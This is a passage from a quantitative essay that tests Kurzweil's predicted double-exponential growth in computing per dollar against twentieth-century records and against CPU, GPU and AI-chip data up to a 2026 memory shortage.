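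The appendix repeats the equation without the caveat. Anyone who compares the forecast with real hardware has to decide which kind of calculation to count. A hundredfold difference matters here because, according to the blog post *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), the machines in Kurzweil's own later list fell short of the forecast for 2023 by about that factor.

### Does twice the spending double the growth rate?

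In the model, the slope of the logarithmic plot rises at the same rate as spending, c4. In the fitted equation, the slope rises by 1.2 percent a year. If both are right, the world's spending on computation also grew by 1.2 percent a year, or 3.4-fold over the twentieth century. But the century began with a few tabulating machines at the American census, and by 2005 the world was spending about a trillion dollars a year on computing, by Kurzweil's figure. Spending must have grown far faster than 1.2 percent a year. If the slope had risen as fast as spending, the line would have bent upward much more sharply than the one Kurzweil drew.

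Economists have tested the same relationship with better data. In many theories of economic growth, the growth rate of technology is proportional to the number of researchers, which is Kurzweil's equation with researchers in place of N. Bloom, Jones and colleagues checked this against Moore's law in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017). They divided the total research spending of 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip equipment by the wages of highly educated workers to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired. Between 1971 and 2014 this number rose 18-fold, or 6.8 percent a year, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years.

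If the growth rate had risen in proportion to research effort, it would also have increased 18-fold, and by 2014 the number of transistors would have been doubling every six weeks. The size of the mismatch depends on which research is counted. Their most conservative measure for the industry shows an eightfold increase in effort and the broadest a 26-fold increase, but none comes close to showing constant returns.

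Kurzweil could object that these economists measured transistors instead of speed per dollar, and research budgets instead of all spending on computation. The first objection helps him little, because the growth rate on his own fitted curve for speed per dollar rose by a factor of only 1.7 between 1971 and 2014. The second is stronger, because his N covers everything the world spends on computing. But that total includes spending on computers used for payroll and games, and it is hard to see why those computers would add more to the knowledge of chip design than chip designers do.

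Bloom and colleagues describe the data with an equation that allows for diminishing returns. In Kurzweil's letters, and with N now standing for research effort, it reads

(dW/dt)/W = c·N/W^β.

The exponent β measures how much harder each further percentage gain becomes as knowledge accumulates. When β is zero, the equation is the same as Kurzweil's. The estimate for chips is 0.2, the mildest diminishing returns of any industry or crop studied in which research productivity was falling. For the American economy as a whole, it is above 3.

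Even a β of 0.2 removes the double exponential. If research effort grows exponentially and β is above zero, technology settles into exponential growth at a rate equal to the growth rate of effort divided by β. For chips that is 6.8 percent divided by 0.2, or 34 percent a year, compounded continuously. At that rate, technology doubles about every two years, which is Moore's law. On this account, the exponential growth of effort kept the line straight rather than bending it upward.

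Spending on computation cannot permanently grow faster than the economy that pays for it, but Kurzweil also assumes that it grows exponentially without end. In his equation, if spending stopped growing, the growth rate would stay at the level it had reached, and the curve would become a straight line on a logarithmic chart. With diminishing returns and constant effort, the growth rate would instead fall toward zero. At a β of 0.2, technology would grow in the long run only as the fifth power of time.

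A lasting upward bend therefore requires either returns to knowledge that do not diminish or research effort whose percentage growth rate keeps rising. Faster growth in effort, for example because investors discover a new use for chips, is enough for a temporary bend, in which the line steepens for some years before it settles at a new constant slope.

### Why Kurzweil rejected equations that reach infinity

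Kurzweil considered his assumptions cautious because independent inventions multiply one another's effects. For example, if a better circuit, a processor that works on several instructions at once and a faster algorithm each double the speed, together they increase it eightfold. If every addition to knowledge multiplies V, V should grow exponentially with W rather than in proportion to it.

Moravec worked out the consequences of that assumption, which also underlies his straight line for unaided human designers. If computers do all the research, their speed is V = −1/t, where t is negative and counts the time left, so V becomes infinite at time zero. If people keep working at a steady pace and computers add to their work, V at first grows exponentially, then faster as the computers' contribution overtakes the human one, and again becomes infinite. Unlike Kurzweil's model, Moravec's has a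 bend caused by machines taking over research.

Moravec thought the assumption "surely too optimistic", since new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. He tried weaker versions and was surprised that nearly all of them still led to infinity. The infinity disappeared only when V was proportional to W. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), he considered a quantity x whose rate of change is x raised to some power. At a power of exactly 1, growth is exponential. At any higher power, x becomes infinite at a finite date, and a power closer to 1 only postpones it. If the unit of time is the period over which x would at first grow by a factor of e, x becomes infinite after one unit at a power of 2, ten units at 1.1 and a hundred units at 1.01.

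*The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* considers similar equations but rejects them, because Kurzweil found it hard to imagine infinite knowledge in a world whose matter and energy are apparently finite, and because he thought the historical trends matched a double exponential. He proposed instead that the rate of change of knowledge, W, contains a term of the form W·log W, by analogy with a network. Robert Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, held that the value of a network with n users grows as n². Kurzweil thought this too high, because the internet does not become twice as valuable to each user when it doubles in size. If its value to each user grows as log n, its total value grows as n·log n. Knowledge that grows at a rate of this form follows a double exponential, which gave Kurzweil a second derivation of that curve, without involving spending.

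The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains why the logarithm makes such a difference. Suppose knowledge W grows at the rate f(W). A small gain dW then takes the time dW/f(W), and adding up these times gives the date at which knowledge reaches any given level. If f(W) is W², the times for all gains from W0 upward add up to 1/W0, so knowledge becomes infinite at a definite date. If f(W) is W·log W, the total grows as log(log W), extremely slowly but without limit, so knowledge is finite at every date.

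Only a narrow range of equations behaves like this. Moravec found that squaring the logarithm brings the infinity back. Ord considers Kurzweil's form plausible if the two factors have separate causes, for instance if the number of researchers grows with W and each researcher's productivity grows with the logarithm of their number. But he adds that diminishing returns or duplicated work could easily push growth out of this range.

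Kurzweil's verbal statement of the law includes a feedback loop that his equations omit, in which people devote more resources to a technology as it becomes more cost-effective. In the equations, spending, N, rises with time and does not depend on V. If spending did respond to V, even in proportion to a small power of V, then dW/dt would be proportional to W raised to a power above 1, and by Moravec's result knowledge would become infinite at a finite date.

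His objection to infinity is also weaker than it looks, because finite matter and energy rule out an endless double exponential too. Sandberg notes that economists also tend to choose equations that exclude explosive growth. He replies that a model that reaches infinity may still describe the present and near future well, even if other factors take over before the infinite date.

Only the historical fit remains, and a hyperbola fits about as well. A hyperbola through the fitted equation's values for 1900, 1950 and 2000 stays within a factor of two of that equation throughout the twentieth century. But in 2030 it is more than ten million times higher than Kurzweil's curve, and in 2039 it becomes infinite.

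## Whether the twentieth-century record curves upward

The case for a double exponential over other curves therefore depends on how well it fits the machines people built. Kurzweil inferred a shrinking doubling time from 49 machines, most of them famous, such as the vacuum-tube computer that predicted Eisenhower's election on CBS television.

A list of famous machines is a weak sample. Forty-nine machines in about 110 years is fewer than one every two years, so whoever picks the machine for a given date also picks its type, and the price of the same performance varies greatly by type. The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compared IBM's stock supercomputer of 2002 with a Dell personal computer of 2004 and found that the same performance cost about 34 times as much on the supercomputer. Two years of progress explain a factor of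 about three, which leaves roughly a tenfold difference between machines of the same date. A list that moves from large computers to small ones will therefore show some acceleration that neither type achieved alone.

### Three readings of one century

Gray's chart in *What Next?* draws on Moravec's data, with additions from Larry Roberts and Gordon Bell. Gray measured performance as operations per second multiplied by the number of bits each operation handles, and divided it by the price of the system. In his first segment, from 1890 to 1960, before transistors took over, performance per dollar doubled every seven years. For computers with discrete electronic parts, it doubled every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985. After 1985, with chips that hold very large numbers of transistors, it doubled every year. Gray credited part of this last rate to software and put the improvement in hardware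 alone at 60 percent a year, a doubling about every eighteen months.

Nordhaus collected a larger sample of 253 devices and tried to measure how fast they could do useful work. He gave the value 1 to a person with pencil and paper who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies two in eighty. For the earliest devices, he essentially measured the speed of addition. For computers from the Second World War until about 1975, he used a formula that also includes memory, the length of the numbers, and input and output time. For later machines, he used standard test programs.

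Linking such different tests could have introduced a large error over a trillionfold range. To check, Nordhaus and a colleague had a Dell computer perform a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications. The Dell was 470 billion times as powerful as a person by this direct test and 410 billion times by the linked index.

Nordhaus found little progress before the Second World War, when the best machines were between ten and a hundred times as fast as a person. In 1909 Burroughs reported that its adding machine made a clerk six times as fast. In 1946 a Japanese abacus champion still beat the most expert electric calculator operator in the American army in Japan at a contest in Tokyo, averaging 75 seconds on the addition tasks against 120. Nordhaus estimated that computing productivity grew by around 3 percent a year until the 1940s, probably about as fast as productivity in the rest of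 the economy.

Then the growth rate jumped, most likely in 1944, although neighboring years fit almost as well. In an earlier version of the study, *The Progress of Computing* (2002), Nordhaus estimated perhaps a tenfold gain in the century before the war and growth of close to 50 percent a year from 1940 to 2002.

The table below gives the doubling times, in years, implied by the three readings. Kurzweil's come from his fitted equation, and Nordhaus's from a regression that lets the growth rate change every ten years from 1945 on.

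| Period | Kurzweil's equation | Gray, in *What Next?* | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–1945 | 3.1 | 7 | No clear growth |
| 1945–1955 | 2.2 | 7 | 1.5 |
| 1955–1965 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| 1965–1975 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| 1975–1985 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1985–1995 | 1.4 | 1 | 0.9 |
| After 1995 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.1 |

The readings differ most for the years before the war. Between 1900 and 1940, price-performance rose about 6,000-fold by Kurzweil's equation, fiftyfold at Gray's rate, and threefold at 3 percent a year. They probably differ partly because Nordhaus added running costs to the price of the machine, and a better adding machine still needed a clerk. But speed also rose slowly in his sample, where the typical machine of 1900 to 1939 was less than three times as fast as the typical machine of the late nineteenth century.

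Nordhaus warned that his early figures could contain large errors. He had found 32 technologies from before 1940 and considered the data for only 12 of them reasonably reliable. Estimates of early machines' performance varied by as much as a factor of three.

The smooth upward curve depends heavily on these uncertain machines, because in Nordhaus's data the doubling time lengthens for forty years after the war, from 1.5 years to 3.2, and then drops below one year after 1985. He could not explain the slow period. A change in the sample may have contributed. The median machine of the 1980s had half the memory of its 1970s counterpart, which suggests that small computers had displaced larger ones.

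Over longer periods, the acceleration is clearer. The price of a calculation fell by 37 percent a year between 1945 and 1980, halving every 22 months, and by 64 percent a year after that, halving every 13 months. Both rates are compounded continuously. Still, one or two increases in the growth rate do not amount to constant acceleration.

### How a corner can pass for a curve

If computing per dollar had doubled every seven years until 1950 and every year and a half after that, the average doubling time would be 7 years for 1900 to 1930, 3.2 years for 1930 to 1960, and 1.5 years for 1960 to 1990. The middle period has an intermediate average because it contains twenty slow years and ten fast ones, which make about nine and a half doublings. The doubling time seems to halve from each period to the next, as it could on a double exponential, although the growth rate changed only once.

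Fitting a curve to the whole record may not reveal the corner either. Over the century, the broken line in this example rises by a factor of about 1.5 trillion, and a double exponential can stay within a factor of five of it throughout. On a chart ten centimeters high, the two lines are never much more than half a centimeter apart. The early data have errors of up to a factor of three, and there is a tenfold spread between types of machine, so nobody could reliably see the difference.

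A reader looking for corners can just as easily make the opposite mistake and find them in a smooth curve. Nagy and colleagues quote the investor Steve Jurvetson's warning that people can tell any story they like by choosing the segments. His warning applies to Gray's chart, where each segment corresponds to a generation of technology.

### Six measures and four shapes

Nagy and colleagues used statistical tests to avoid judging by eye. They took their data from Koh and Magee, who had compiled long records of how well machines store, transmit and process information. Each of these three tasks has one series for performance and one for performance per dollar. Five of the six series go back to the nineteenth century. The storage data run from punch cards to optical disks, and the calculation data run from mechanical calculators to supercomputers and personal computers. Koh and Magee had fitted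 a plain exponential to each series.

Like Koh and Magee, Nagy and colleagues used only the points that set a record. A machine enters the series only if it outperformed every earlier machine in the data. This rule gives an analyst much less freedom than choosing famous machines does. It also suits incomplete data, because an analyst needs to know only the best device at each date, but it leaves fewer points.

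Ordinary regression treats each point's error, its distance from the trend, as independent of the others. Errors in computing records are correlated, since a design that puts machines ahead of the trend one year is likely to keep them ahead the next. An analyst who counts such a run of points as independent evidence can mistake a temporary lead for a lasting bend. The researchers therefore modeled the correlation between two errors d years apart as exp(−d/ρ), where ρ, estimated from the data, is the time over which the correlation fades.

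For the trend itself they used the formula

y = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ),

where y is performance, t is the date, and α and β set the level and the pace. The shape depends on λ. As λ approaches zero, the formula becomes an ordinary exponential. A positive λ means slower growth than that. A negative λ gives a hyperbola that becomes infinite in the year −(α + 1/λ)/β.

In all six series λ was negative and statistically significant, so the researchers rejected the plain exponential every time. This is the best evidence from the period that information technology had sped up over the long run, and it covers storage and communication as well as calculation. But the dates at which the fitted hyperbolas become infinite had such large standard errors that the researchers considered any meaningful timing impossible. A forecaster could not have used them to argue for or against 2030 or 2045.

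The same six series gave Nagy and colleagues a chance to compare the hyperbola with other shapes. They fitted Kurzweil's double exponential and a line with one break, and let the data determine the date of the break. A more flexible curve nearly always fits better, so they scored each one by the Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = (number of parameters) × log(number of data points) − 2 × log(likelihood).

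The likelihood measures how probable the data are if the curve is right. A lower score is better, and an extra parameter lowers the score only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty for adding it. The plain exponential has four parameters, including two for the errors. The hyperbola and the double exponential have five, and the broken line has six.

Despite the penalty, the broken line beat the hyperbola in five of the six series, all but raw transmission speed. The double exponential, Kurzweil's preferred shape, did worse than the hyperbola in four of the six. That put it third, but the differences were much too small to rank the three shapes, and the researchers thought the double exponential might still give the best predictions.

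They also rejected the plain exponential in favor of the broken line in all six series. That result may look stronger than it is, because searching every possible break date gives many chances to fit noise. The finding that λ is negative does not have this weakness.

The broken line scored best, but the researchers had little confidence in it for forecasting. If the growth rate changed once for no known reason, it could change again. Unlike Nordhaus, they did not treat the break dates as the dates of technological revolutions.

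In an appendix, Nagy and colleagues sketched a theory of how these shapes could arise. They supposed that an innovation has separate requirements and arrives only when engineers have met the last of them. If the requirements are numerous and sufficiently independent, the arrival date usually follows one of three standard probability distributions. Together with an assumption about how the costs of independent technologies add up, this gives the formula for y above. One of the distributions produces a hyperbola, another an exponential and the third something slower, so the theory is consistent with all three, and choosing among them requires data.

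### Tuomi's objection

The innovation theorist Ilkka Tuomi had made a more basic objection in 2002, arguing in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that the semiconductor record was too irregular to count as exponential. The number of transistors on Intel's microprocessors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 chip of the 1980s, and every 54 months from the Pentium to the Pentium II. The count then rose sharply because Intel began to put more memory on the same piece of silicon. One version of its Celeron processor had 7.5 million transistors in June 1998, and a version with added memory had 19 million a few months later.

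Tuomi also showed how much depends on the date an analyst assigns to a chip. A 16-kilobit memory chip was available in 1976, but shipment data suggested that it was cheapest to produce in 1983. At one doubling every two years, moving a point by seven years is equivalent to changing its value elevenfold. Most charts of Moore's law do not indicate which date they use.

Prices also fell more slowly than in the popular version of Moore's law, the frequent claim that the price of computing halved every 18 months. By the early 1990s, economists who adjusted computer prices for quality had found declines of 20 to 30 percent a year, or a halving every 23 to 37 months. Mollick (2006) similarly found that praise for Moore's law seemed out of place beside its actual performance.

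These figures refute the 18-month rule and the idea of a steady pace, but they are compatible with long-run exponential growth. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,250 transistors in 1971, and the Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000. On average, the count doubled about every two years, the pace Moore predicted in 1975.

Some of Tuomi's price data even point to acceleration. Quality-adjusted prices of desktop computers fell by 18 percent a year from 1976 to 1989, by 34 percent a year over the next five years, and by 41 percent a year over the five after that. The decline in memory chip prices slowed, however, from 41 percent a year in the late 1970s to 19 percent a year between 1986 and 1996.

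The price of a whole computer is also a poor guide to the price of a calculation. Nordhaus cites a Dell that cost $809 in late 2005 and contained a processor worth $218. The rest paid for the disk drive, software, case and other components, which get cheaper much more slowly. In the 1990s, studies of personal computers found that prices fell by about 38 percent a year, while Nordhaus's measure of the cost of computing power fell by about 58 percent. Much of Tuomi's price evidence therefore does not bear on Kurzweil's claim, which was about the cost of computing power.

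According to KurzweilAI's *Kurzweil debates ‘law of accelerating returns’ with Denton, Tuomi* (2003), the two men were to debate the law at a conference that year. In a written reply, Kurzweil recalled a computer he had used at MIT in 1967, which performed 250,000 instructions per second and cost several million dollars. He had recently paid $2,000 for one that performed a billion per second. If Tuomi were right, he wrote, neither machine could have existed. He accused Tuomi of trying to prove that information technology grew only linearly.

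Tuomi had not claimed that. In *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber attributed the dispute to different uses of the word "exponential". Tuomi used it strictly, for growth at a constant percentage rate, while Kurzweil used it loosely, for very fast growth over a long time.

Kurzweil's example is good evidence of fast growth. If "several million" means four million, a dollar bought eight million times as much speed after about 36 years, a doubling every nineteen months even before adjusting for inflation. But a straight line, a broken line and an upward curve can all pass through the same two points, so the example doesn't show how the growth rate changed over those years, the question that divided Kurzweil from Gray and Nordhaus.

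### From the record to 2030

The curve's shape makes little difference to a forecast for 2030. On Kurzweil's curve, price-performance rises about a billionfold between 2000 and 2030. Extending Gray's last segment as a straight line, with one doubling a year, gives thirty doublings over the same period, also about a billionfold. The two forecasts agree because Kurzweil's equation starts with a doubling time slightly longer than Gray's and ends with one slightly shorter.

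The choice of which past growth rate to extend makes a much larger difference. Computing per dollar would grow about 200-million-fold in those thirty years at the average pace Nordhaus measured after 1980, but only 66,000-fold at his average for 1945 to 1980. Both rates had lasted for decades. The data available in the 2000s showed that computing had sped up since 1900, but they gave no reason to assume that the fast pace of the 1990s would continue, let alone increase.

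## Computing per dollar since 2001

Computing per dollar did not keep growing as fast as it had in the 1990s. Ordinary processors improved much more slowly after the mid-2000s, while chips of another design took over the calculations that artificial intelligence (AI) needs and kept improving at a respectable rate. All the measured trends since then are slower than the one Kurzweil drew, but the size of the gap depends heavily on which chips an analyst counts and how the analyst defines a calculation.

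### The slowdown in ordinary processors

*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended Nordhaus's approach to 2022. It matched the prices of central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors that run most software, with their scores on standard test programs. These tests measure either how quickly a machine finishes one task or how many tasks it finishes in a given time. Averaged across four tests, computing per dollar grew by 57 percent a year from 2000 to 2005, 23 percent a year from 2005 to 2015 and 3 percent a year from 2015 to 2022. (The paper's table gives changes in the base-10 logarithm of cost, so the 57 percent here appears there as 19.5 percent.) The doubling time rose from a year and a half to more than three years, and then to more than twenty.

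The last figure is probably too pessimistic. On one of the four tests, the cost of computing rose after 2015, perhaps because AI users were bidding for the same machines and the pandemic disrupted supply. On the other three, computing per dollar still grew by about 9 percent a year. Coyle and Hampton fixed the break dates in advance, choosing 2015 mainly to make the periods similar in length, so their regression cannot show exactly when the second slowdown began.

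An earlier check by Grace (2017) for AI Impacts reached a similar conclusion. She found conflicting prices and speeds throughout the data, but her two best sources agreed that progress had slowed, from a tenfold drop in the price of computing about every four years to one about every twelve. She noted that points on a chart covering fifteen orders of magnitude can be wrong by a factor of a thousand without obscuring the overall trend, but errors that large would hide a few years of progress.

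The main cause of the slowdown is heat. For decades chipmakers relied on Dennard scaling, the rule that a chip's power consumption depends on its area and not on how many transistors it holds. A transistor uses power roughly in proportion to C·V²·f, where C is its capacitance (the charge it moves per volt), V the voltage and f the clock speed. If engineers shrink every dimension by a factor of 1.4, twice as many transistors fit in the same area, and each can switch 1.4 times as fast. Capacitance falls by the same factor, and if the voltage does too, V² halves. Each transistor then uses half as much power, so the new chip has twice as many transistors and runs faster without getting hotter.

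Around 2004, engineers could no longer keep lowering the voltage as transistors shrank, because the transistors would leak too much current. At a constant voltage, the same shrinkage doubles the heat, so clock speeds stalled. In Kurzweil's account, smaller circuits were both more numerous and faster, and the gain in speed was now gone.

Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. A second core helps a computer do two tasks at once but often does little to speed up a single task. In Coyle and Hampton's data, the speed at which chips finish one task therefore rose more slowly after 2005, while the number of tasks they finish in a given time kept rising at about the old rate until 2015. Factories for the smallest transistors also grew more expensive, which offset part of the saving from each new generation.

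### Parallel chips and shorter numbers

Nvidia and other companies designed graphics processing units (GPUs) to draw images for video games. A GPU applies the same instruction to many pieces of data at once. Neural networks consist mostly of matrix multiplications, which break down into huge numbers of identical small steps, so they run much better on GPUs than on CPUs.

The research group Epoch AI compared 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that speed per dollar doubled every 2.46 years. For the GPUs that AI researchers commonly used, it doubled every 2.07 years, though Epoch suspected that this was partly because laboratories had switched to better cards. Earlier estimates of the doubling time ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years, which supports Grace's point about noise. Coyle and Hampton found that GPU progress had slowed too, from 39 percent a year before 2015 to 21 percent a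 year afterwards.

Nvidia's chips for data centers did better. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) covers 102 of them, released from 2007 to 2025. The chips' speed doubled every 1.43 years for calculations with 16-bit numbers and every 1.67 years with 32-bit numbers. Because prices also doubled about every five years, speed per dollar rose by 41 percent a year for 16-bit calculations and 31 percent for 32-bit, or about three percentage points more after adjusting for inflation. Power consumption doubled only every fifteen years across the whole range, though the top model's rose from 171 watts to 1,100.

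The format matters because halving the length of the numbers usually doubles the speed of processing them. A 16-bit number is less exact than a 32-bit number, but neural networks still work well despite the rounding. Nvidia added 16-bit circuits in 2016 and a year later introduced tensor cores, which multiply small blocks of numbers in one step. Together, these changes raised 16-bit speed roughly tenfold. The 2024 chips added 4-bit formats.

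This source of growth is nearly exhausted. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, and only two more are possible before a number is a single bit. Del Sozzo and colleagues consider further gains of this kind implausible. For the same reason they reject "Huang's law", the claim, named after Nvidia's chief executive, that GPUs speed up 25-fold every five years. That rate would be close to Kurzweil's, but it is based on comparing 16-bit speeds on older chips with 4-bit speeds on newer ones, and it ignores price.

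Other uses of computing gained much less. The 64-bit speed of Nvidia's best chips, which matters for scientific simulation, has fallen since 2022 because the company gives 64-bit circuits less room. The rate per dollar at which a GPU can move data to and from its memory grew only about 8 percent a year, so programs that mostly move data have benefited little from the extra arithmetic.

In August 2026 Epoch AI published a measure that accounts for the change of format. It multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, adds up the results for all the AI chips sold in a quarter, and divides by what buyers paid for them. In 2025 dollars, the average rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ bit-operations per second per dollar in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10¹² at the end of 2025. The fitted trend is growth of 49 percent a year, which means a doubling every 1.7 years, with a plausible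 range of 1.4 to 2.3 years.

Twelve quarters are a short record, and growth was uneven. The average barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. But Epoch found that Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, which works out to a similar pace over nine years, with a doubling about every 1.7 years.

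| Estimate | Hardware | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs | 2000–2005 | 57% | 1.5 |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs | 2005–2015 | 23% | 3.4 |
| Coyle and Hampton | CPUs | 2015–2022 | 3% | 21 |
| Epoch AI | GPUs, 32-bit | 2006–2021 | 33% | 2.5 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues | Nvidia data center GPUs, 16-bit | 2007–2025 | 41% | 2.0 |
| Epoch AI | AI chips sold | 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 |
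| Kurzweil's formula | Any | 2025 | 118% | 0.9 |

In 2012 Modis argued that a trend at its knee could increase at most another fourteenfold. The 37-fold gain also shows that this limit was too low for computing per dollar, though it would have seemed about right to anyone who looked only at CPUs, which gained little more than a factor of two between 2012 and 2022 by Coyle and Hampton's rates. Kurzweil had replied that a new technology would take over from the old one. GPUs did, but they didn't restore the earlier rate of improvement. A doubling every 1.7 years is close to the average Nordhaus found for 1945 to 1980 and much slower than his average for the years after that.

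### Kurzweil's formula and the hardware of 2025

At the end of 2025, $1,000 spent on average AI chips bought 1.4 × 10¹⁵ bit-operations per second. Dividing by eight gives 1.75 × 10¹⁴ operations per second on 8-bit numbers. Kurzweil's formula gives 5 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second for 2025, nearly 300 times as many. But he used dollars of about 2000, and American consumer prices have risen by some 87 percent since then. With that adjustment, the shortfall is about 150-fold, and the hardware of 2025 matches the formula's value for 2018.

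The table below repeats the comparison for other ways of counting. The last two columns allow for inflation.

| What $1,000 buys in 2025 | Calculations per second | Shortfall | Year in the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's TPU v6e, 8-bit | 4.5 × 10¹⁴ | 60-fold | 2020 |
| Average AI chip, 4-bit | 3.5 × 10¹⁴ | 77-fold | 2019 |
| Average AI chip, 8-bit | 1.75 × 10¹⁴ | 150-fold | 2018 |
| Average AI chip, 16-bit | 8.8 × 10¹³ | 310-fold | 2017 |
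| Nvidia H100, 8-bit | 7.6 × 10¹³ | 350-fold | 2017 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 at its list price, ordinary 32-bit | 5.2 × 10¹³ | 510-fold | 2017 |
| Nvidia H100, ordinary 32-bit | 2.6 × 10¹² | 10,000-fold | 2012 |

Google's chip ranks first partly because Epoch measures its cost differently. Google designs the chip for its own use, so Epoch counts what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's large profit. The conversions between formats are also approximate, since halving the length of the numbers does not always double a chip's speed. Nvidia's B300, for example, is about three times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 8-bit ones.

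Two features of Epoch's method make the shortfall look smaller than it is. Kurzweil divided the speed of a whole computer by its price, while Epoch counts only the AI chip and leaves out the server around it. Epoch also uses the peak speed on the specification sheet, which real programs seldom reach.

Kurzweil assumed that hardware could do a hundred times as many neural-network calculations as ordinary ones. The H100's tensor cores perform 8-bit operations about thirty times as fast as its other circuits perform ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, so he was right that neural-network calculations run faster. An analyst who counts ordinary calculations should therefore lower the curve a hundredfold, to 5 × 10¹⁴ for 2025, which reduces the hardware's shortfall. The RTX 5090, a graphics card for gamers, fell short of that figure by a factor of only about five at its list price, and the H100 by a factor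 of about a hundred.

The gap is widening in every row, because the formula's prediction doubles about twice as fast as actual computing per dollar. If AI chips keep improving by 49 percent a year, $1,000 in 2030 will buy less than a thousandth of the computing the formula predicts.

### The third dimension

Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits to take over from Moore's law and called them the "sixth paradigm". He reasoned that chips are flat, while the brain gets its power from a vast number of slow connections packed into a volume. He had high hopes for carbon nanotubes, tiny cylinders of carbon atoms, and calculated that a cubic inch of nanotube circuitry would be a million times as powerful as a brain. Around 2002, he expected the move to three dimensions in ten or fifteen years. Kurzweil (2007) said that a nanotube-based circuit was due on the market the next year.

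Nanotubes have not displaced silicon. Three-dimensional chips did arrive roughly on Kurzweil's schedule, but in memory. Laurent (2026) explains in *HBM, DRAM & AI Demand* that high-bandwidth memory consists of vertically stacked memory chips. Nvidia has used it in data center GPUs since 2016. It moves data much faster than flat memory, but it is expensive, which is one reason memory speed per dollar has risen so slowly. Nvidia still builds computing circuits mostly side by side. When its chips approached the largest area that the printing equipment can expose at once, the company joined two of them edge to edge in the Blackwell generation.

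His date for the end of Moore's law is harder to judge. Chipmakers were still fitting more transistors onto a chip after 2019, but more slowly and at a higher cost. AI computing per dollar improved in those years largely because of parallel chips that work with low-precision numbers. Kurzweil had anticipated that too in his remarks on neural-network calculations, though he expected partly analog circuits to perform them.

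### The shortage of 2026

The stacked memory that AI chips need has since become scarce. It competes for factory capacity with ordinary DRAM, the working memory of every computer, and three companies make about 90 percent of the world's supply. According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, worldwide DRAM revenue rose 369 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, while shipments grew only about 4 percent. The average price must therefore have more than quadrupled.

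Consumers were affected first. The RTX 5090 went on sale for $1,999 in January 2025. In mid-November 2026 the cheapest one at Newegg cost $6,599, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. A dollar spent on the card therefore bought less than a third as much computing as it had 22 months earlier. At the pace of improvement Epoch measured for 2006 to 2021, recovering that loss would take four years.

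That card is an extreme case. UNIAN's *Геймери залишаться без ПК* describes an October survey of ten countries, which found that graphics cards cost 44 percent more than their list prices on average. The RTX 5090 became somewhat cheaper in late November, but TecnoAndroid's *RTX 5090 in calo* (2026) reports that the average card's price rose another 6 percent that month.

The effect on data centers is less clear, because Epoch's series stops at the end of 2025. Ferreira (2026), in *AI server makers hike prices up to 45%*, reported that manufacturers were raising prices by up to 45 percent months after customers had signed contracts. A 45 percent increase cancels about eleven months of progress at Epoch's rate.

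Higher memory prices may have a smaller effect on the AI chips themselves. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63 percent of their component cost at the end of 2025, but Nvidia charges far more for its chips than they cost to make. The investor newsletter streetsignal puts stacked memory at only about 8 percent of the selling price of a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If the price of that memory tripled and Nvidia passed on just the extra cost, the chip would cost about 16 percent more.

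Forecasts of when the shortage will end vary. According to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*, the chairman of the memory maker SK Hynix expects production to fall 20 percent short of demand until at least 2030, the head of the computer maker Acer thinks prices could level off in 2027, and some analysts predict a glut in 2029. In Kurzweil's model, more spending on computation makes speed per dollar grow faster, but in 2026 the number of factories was fixed, so the extra spending made computing more expensive for many buyers. New factories may reverse that, but they take years to build.

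### Joy's straight line

Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, set an easier target than Kurzweil, a millionfold gain in the power of machines between 2000 and 2030, or one doubling every eighteen months. Speed per dollar is a fairer test than power, because anyone can get more power by spending more. A reasonable starting point is the 2.5 billion calculations per second that Kurzweil's formula gives for $1,000 in 2000.

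CPUs fell far short of Joy's pace, which required a 26,000-fold gain by 2022. Coyle and Hampton measured a gain of about 100-fold, or nearly 1,000-fold on the tests where more cores raise the score.

Graphics cards came close to Joy's line. AMD's RX 7600, which cost $270 in 2023, performs about 21.5 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers. After inflation, that is 56,000 times the speed per dollar of 2000, compared with 41,000 on the line. The RTX 5090 at its list price reached about 39,000 in early 2025, when the line was at 100,000, so it was two years behind. Measured in 8-bit operations, Nvidia's RTX 4090 of 2022 was about seven times above the line.

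At the prices of November 2026, however, the RTX 5090 offers only about 12,000 times the 32-bit speed per dollar of 2000, compared with 250,000 times on Joy's line. If prices had held and the speed per dollar of graphics cards had kept doubling every two and a half years from the RX 7600 on, the gain by 2030 would have been about 400,000-fold. Joy's forecast would then have been wrong by a factor of two or three, which is very good for a thirty-year forecast. But part of that success comes from comparing the CPU of an ordinary computer in 2000 with a specialized parallel chip in 2023, and software that cannot use such a chip gained far less.

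### A defense of the long curve

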